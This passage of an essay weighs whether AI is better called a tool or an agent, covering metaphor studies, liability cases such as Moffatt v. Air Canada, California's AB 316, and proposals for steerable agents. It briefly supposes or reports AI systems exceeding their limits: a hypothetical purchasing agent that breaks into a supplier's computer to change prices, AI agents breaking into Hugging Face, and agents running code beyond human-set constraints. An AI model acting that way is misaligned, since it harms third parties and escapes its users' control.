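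The answers also helped to predict how far people trusted AI. Age, sex, ethnicity and amount of AI use explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21 per cent. For willingness to use AI in future, the figure rose from 10 to 18 per cent. Cheng and colleagues say that they cannot tell cause from effect. People may trust AI because they think of it as a friend, or call it a friend because they have come to trust it. The survey also ended before AI agents became common products, so most people were probably describing chatbots.

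The best-known experiment on whether metaphors change opinions is about crime rather than AI. *AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, describes this 2011 study, in which people read about crime as either a beast or a virus. Those who read the beast version were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement. But most of those who read the virus version recommended it too, and Gerard Steen and colleagues later failed to reproduce the effect, so a single word probably does not change many minds by itself.

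Metaphors may have a greater effect over decades, when institutions adopt them. Maas collects 55 comparisons for AI and argues that they influence policy at every stage, from which inventions attract money to how judges interpret statutes. The word "agent" draws attention to goals, incentives and the ways someone acting for another person may fail to do what that person wants, while "tool" draws attention to reliability and engineering.

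The Soviet Union is his most relevant example. In the early 1950s, official campaigns condemned cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to regard computers as "tools to think with" rather than thinking machines. They worked on managing large systems instead, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Meanwhile, the United States spent about a billion dollars on a military programme to build thinking machines. The word "tool" may have contributed to this difference, but the Soviet state could punish scientists for their theories, which is a much stronger way to direct research.

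### Blame and compensation

If a carpenter's hammer injures a passer-by, the victim can blame the carpenter, or the manufacturer if a defect made the head fly off. If the carpenter's employee drops the hammer, the victim can usually sue both the employee and the employer, who is liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Calling AI an agent seems to add someone to blame in the same way, but a victim who could blame only the AI would get no money, because an AI system owns nothing and, unlike a Roman slave, has no fund set aside by a master for its debts.

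A small Canadian case shows that calling AI a tool or an agent may make little difference. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page on the site stating that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

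In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Companies are normally liable for what their human representatives tell customers, so calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped the airline.

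American judges have used both ideas, depending on whom the claimant was suing. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, and says the software discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let his case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly let the company reject candidates for them. She distinguished this role from selling a spreadsheet. Under this theory, the agent was Workday, not its software. She did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

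In another case, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had been talking to. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to go ahead where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas the chatbot expressed. *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) reports that by January 2026, Character.AI and OpenAI were facing more than a dozen lawsuits over serious harms.

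California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. A developer could point out, for example, that a customer had switched off the system's safeguards. The statute does not decide which developer, modifier or user is liable.

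*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four experiments on how people assign responsibility within a team. In one, 602 people judged misconduct in a bank's loan department. When the harm was serious, they rated the human worker's responsibility at about 66 out of 100 if the worker's teammate was an AI and about 51 if the teammate was a person. The paper's proposed explanation is that people think an AI has less autonomy than a human colleague, so they assign more of the responsibility to the human worker.

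People also blame AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a hacking attack in which either a human instructed an AI or an AI instructed a human. When the one carrying out the attack had a medium degree of agency, participants blamed it more than the one giving the instructions, whether it was the human or the AI. The results are compatible, because someone can put part of the blame on an AI and still judge a person who worked with an AI more harshly than one who worked with a colleague.

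### Whether the law has to choose a word

Legislators faced this question before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every American state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to make contracts even if no person reviews them. The official commentary explains that such a program is a tool of its user, who is generally responsible for the results. The drafters saw no contradiction in using both words, though they expected that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically. Harari does not treat the word "agent" as settling the legal question either, since he opposes giving AI legal personality.

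Courts can settle most claims about money without deciding whether AI is a tool or an agent, just as judges worked out who should pay for a dog bite without deciding whether the dog was an agent. They need to know who could have prevented the harm, who profited from the risk and what the parties had promised each other.

The facts that lead people to call AI an agent can still matter a great deal in a negligence case. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to order stock as cheaply as possible, and it breaks into a supplier's computer to change the prices. To win a negligence claim, the supplier would usually have to show that the shopkeeper should have foreseen this kind of break-in. AB 316 would stop the shopkeeper from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but he could still argue that nobody could have expected it to break into a computer. That argument will weaken as such incidents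 become better known, much as a dog's keeper could no longer claim that a bite was unexpected once the dog had bitten someone.

Criminal law leaves a wider gap, because computer-crime statutes generally require a person to have known or intended that the access was unauthorised. If an AI system breaks into a computer without being instructed to, there may be no person who had that knowledge or intent. Legislators could make it an offence to run dangerous systems recklessly. They would have to define which systems the offence covers, perhaps by how long a system can act unsupervised and what it can access, and they could do this without calling any system an agent.

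### The Turing Trap

Many economists think the kind of AI that companies build matters more than whether we call it a tool or an agent. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose payroll study found fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI, made this argument in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed testing a machine by whether it could imitate a person well enough to fool a judge. Brynjolfsson thinks imitating people is a poor goal for the whole field.

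He first argues that imitating humans is too low a target. Suppose an inventor in ancient Greece had built robots to do every task that Greeks did then, such as herding sheep, making pots and weaving tunics. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing things that nobody could do before.

A machine that closely imitates workers can replace them, and they lose their bargaining power. People who augment their work with machines are still needed, so they can insist on a share of the proceeds. Brynjolfsson calls imitation a trap because workers who lose their economic power may also lose the political power to change course. He thinks engineers, managers and governments all have too much incentive to automate. Replacing a worker with a machine is easier than redesigning the job, for example,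 and the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital.

Augmentation can be hard to recognise. An accountant who can do twice as much work with AI has gained an ability, but her firm may then need only half as many accountants. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) uses a stricter test, which is whether a technology makes human skills and expertise more valuable. A route planner helps any driver find an address, but it fails this test for a taxi driver who spent years memorising the streets.

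More than 200 economists and AI experts agreed in July 2026 on the need for incentives and institutions that would steer AI "in a direction that complements humans", according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Hugging Face researchers had proposed a firmer limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), more than a year before AI agents broke into their company. The researchers were most concerned about systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints that people have set.

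### Agents designed for working together

In October 2026, Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, turned the general goal into problems for engineers. They complain that Silicon Valley treats automation as the natural direction of AI, when it could develop in several directions. They think too much research aims at automation, though they do not oppose all automation.

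One problem Unger and Narayanan raise is how to build "white-box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties while they work. Most current agents are judged only by what they deliver. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed, so coding agents learned to produce only the files a computer runs and not the code programmers read. Programmers could then accept or reject a program but could not help write it. Unger and Narayanan think lawyers, doctors and scientists are in roughly this position, because there are few public records of how people in these professions reach their results.

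Companies are now collecting records of how people do their jobs, mostly to automate more of those jobs. The same recording of how a lawyer drafts a contract could train an agent that explains its drafting to her or one that replaces her, so better data alone will not determine whether AI helps workers or replaces them.

A white-box agent may not improve people's decisions just by showing its work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's advice without making their joint decisions more accurate. The agent would probably help most if it showed things people can check, such as the clause a lawyer's agent relied on.

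Speed is another problem, because users currently have to choose between a chatbot that answers quickly but superficially and an agent that is thorough but slow. Unger and Narayanan compare the slow agent to someone who leaves the room for 20 minutes whenever you ask a question. Many programmers report that supervising coding agents overloads them and disrupts the absorbed concentration that psychologists call flow. Unger and Narayanan hope that faster agents could restore flow, though they present this as a hypothesis. Licklider made much the same complaint about computers in 1960, and faster computers did help people think.

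They also want people to be able to steer an agent continually. Someone who delegates a task is present at the start and the finish, but the important choices may come in between. As *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out, when an agent sends an email, its user has to judge whether it should have sent one at all, as well as whether the email is correct. By the time she reads it, she can no longer stop it from being sent. Some products already allow a basic form of steering. *Steering*, an announcement from Dust, which sells AI agents, describes how users can watch each step and redirect the agent without losing its progress.

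### Whether anyone would buy them

The obvious objection is that most buyers want finished work. Someone who pays for a tax return doesn't want to help prepare it. Even people who would benefit from taking part may not enjoy it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also cites research on designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's advice. The designs reduced over-reliance, but users found them less convenient or satisfying.

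Whether steering saves time depends on how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose a lawyer hands a contract review to an agent and spends 10 minutes checking the result. One time in four, the agent gets her client's aim wrong and she needs two hours to repair the work, so each review takes her 40 minutes on average. If she steers the agent instead, she spends 25 minutes and the review goes wrong only one time in 20, which brings the average down to 31 minutes. But if a better model gets the aim wrong only one time in 15 without steering, handing the work over takes her 18 minutes on average, while steering still takes at least 25.

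On these figures, improvements in AI work against the programme, as one would expect from Gwern's argument from competition. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's views and not the company's, likewise argues that if human involvement only slows a business down, its managers will have "a powerful incentive to take their hands off the wheel".

Unger and Narayanan reply that trying to automate everything has already disappointed some businesses, and that a small but growing number are changing course. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compares this to electrification. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and changed nothing else, with disappointing results. The large gains came some 40 years later, after they had reorganised factories around the assembly line. Similarly, a firm that replaces an employee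 with an AI agent may be missing a better way to organise the work. The example is good evidence that early buyers can misjudge a technology, but it does not show that the better arrangement will need as many people.

Arguments for tools that amplify human ability will weaken as AI improves if they rely on the faults of current AI. A more durable argument is that people sometimes discover what they want by taking part in the work. A couple planning a house may not know that they care about morning light until they see a plan without it, and better drawing skills would not have let the architect know this beforehand. Engelbart wanted people involved throughout their work for the same reason, though it applies much less to tasks like tax returns.

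Liability could also create demand for AI agents that companies can steer. A hospital or bank that cannot blame the AI for a mistake has to be able to show how it reached a decision, and an agent that displays its sources and stops for approval makes this easier. Legal rules and agent design therefore affect each other. If companies could escape liability by pointing to an agent's autonomy, they would have less reason to pay for one they can steer.
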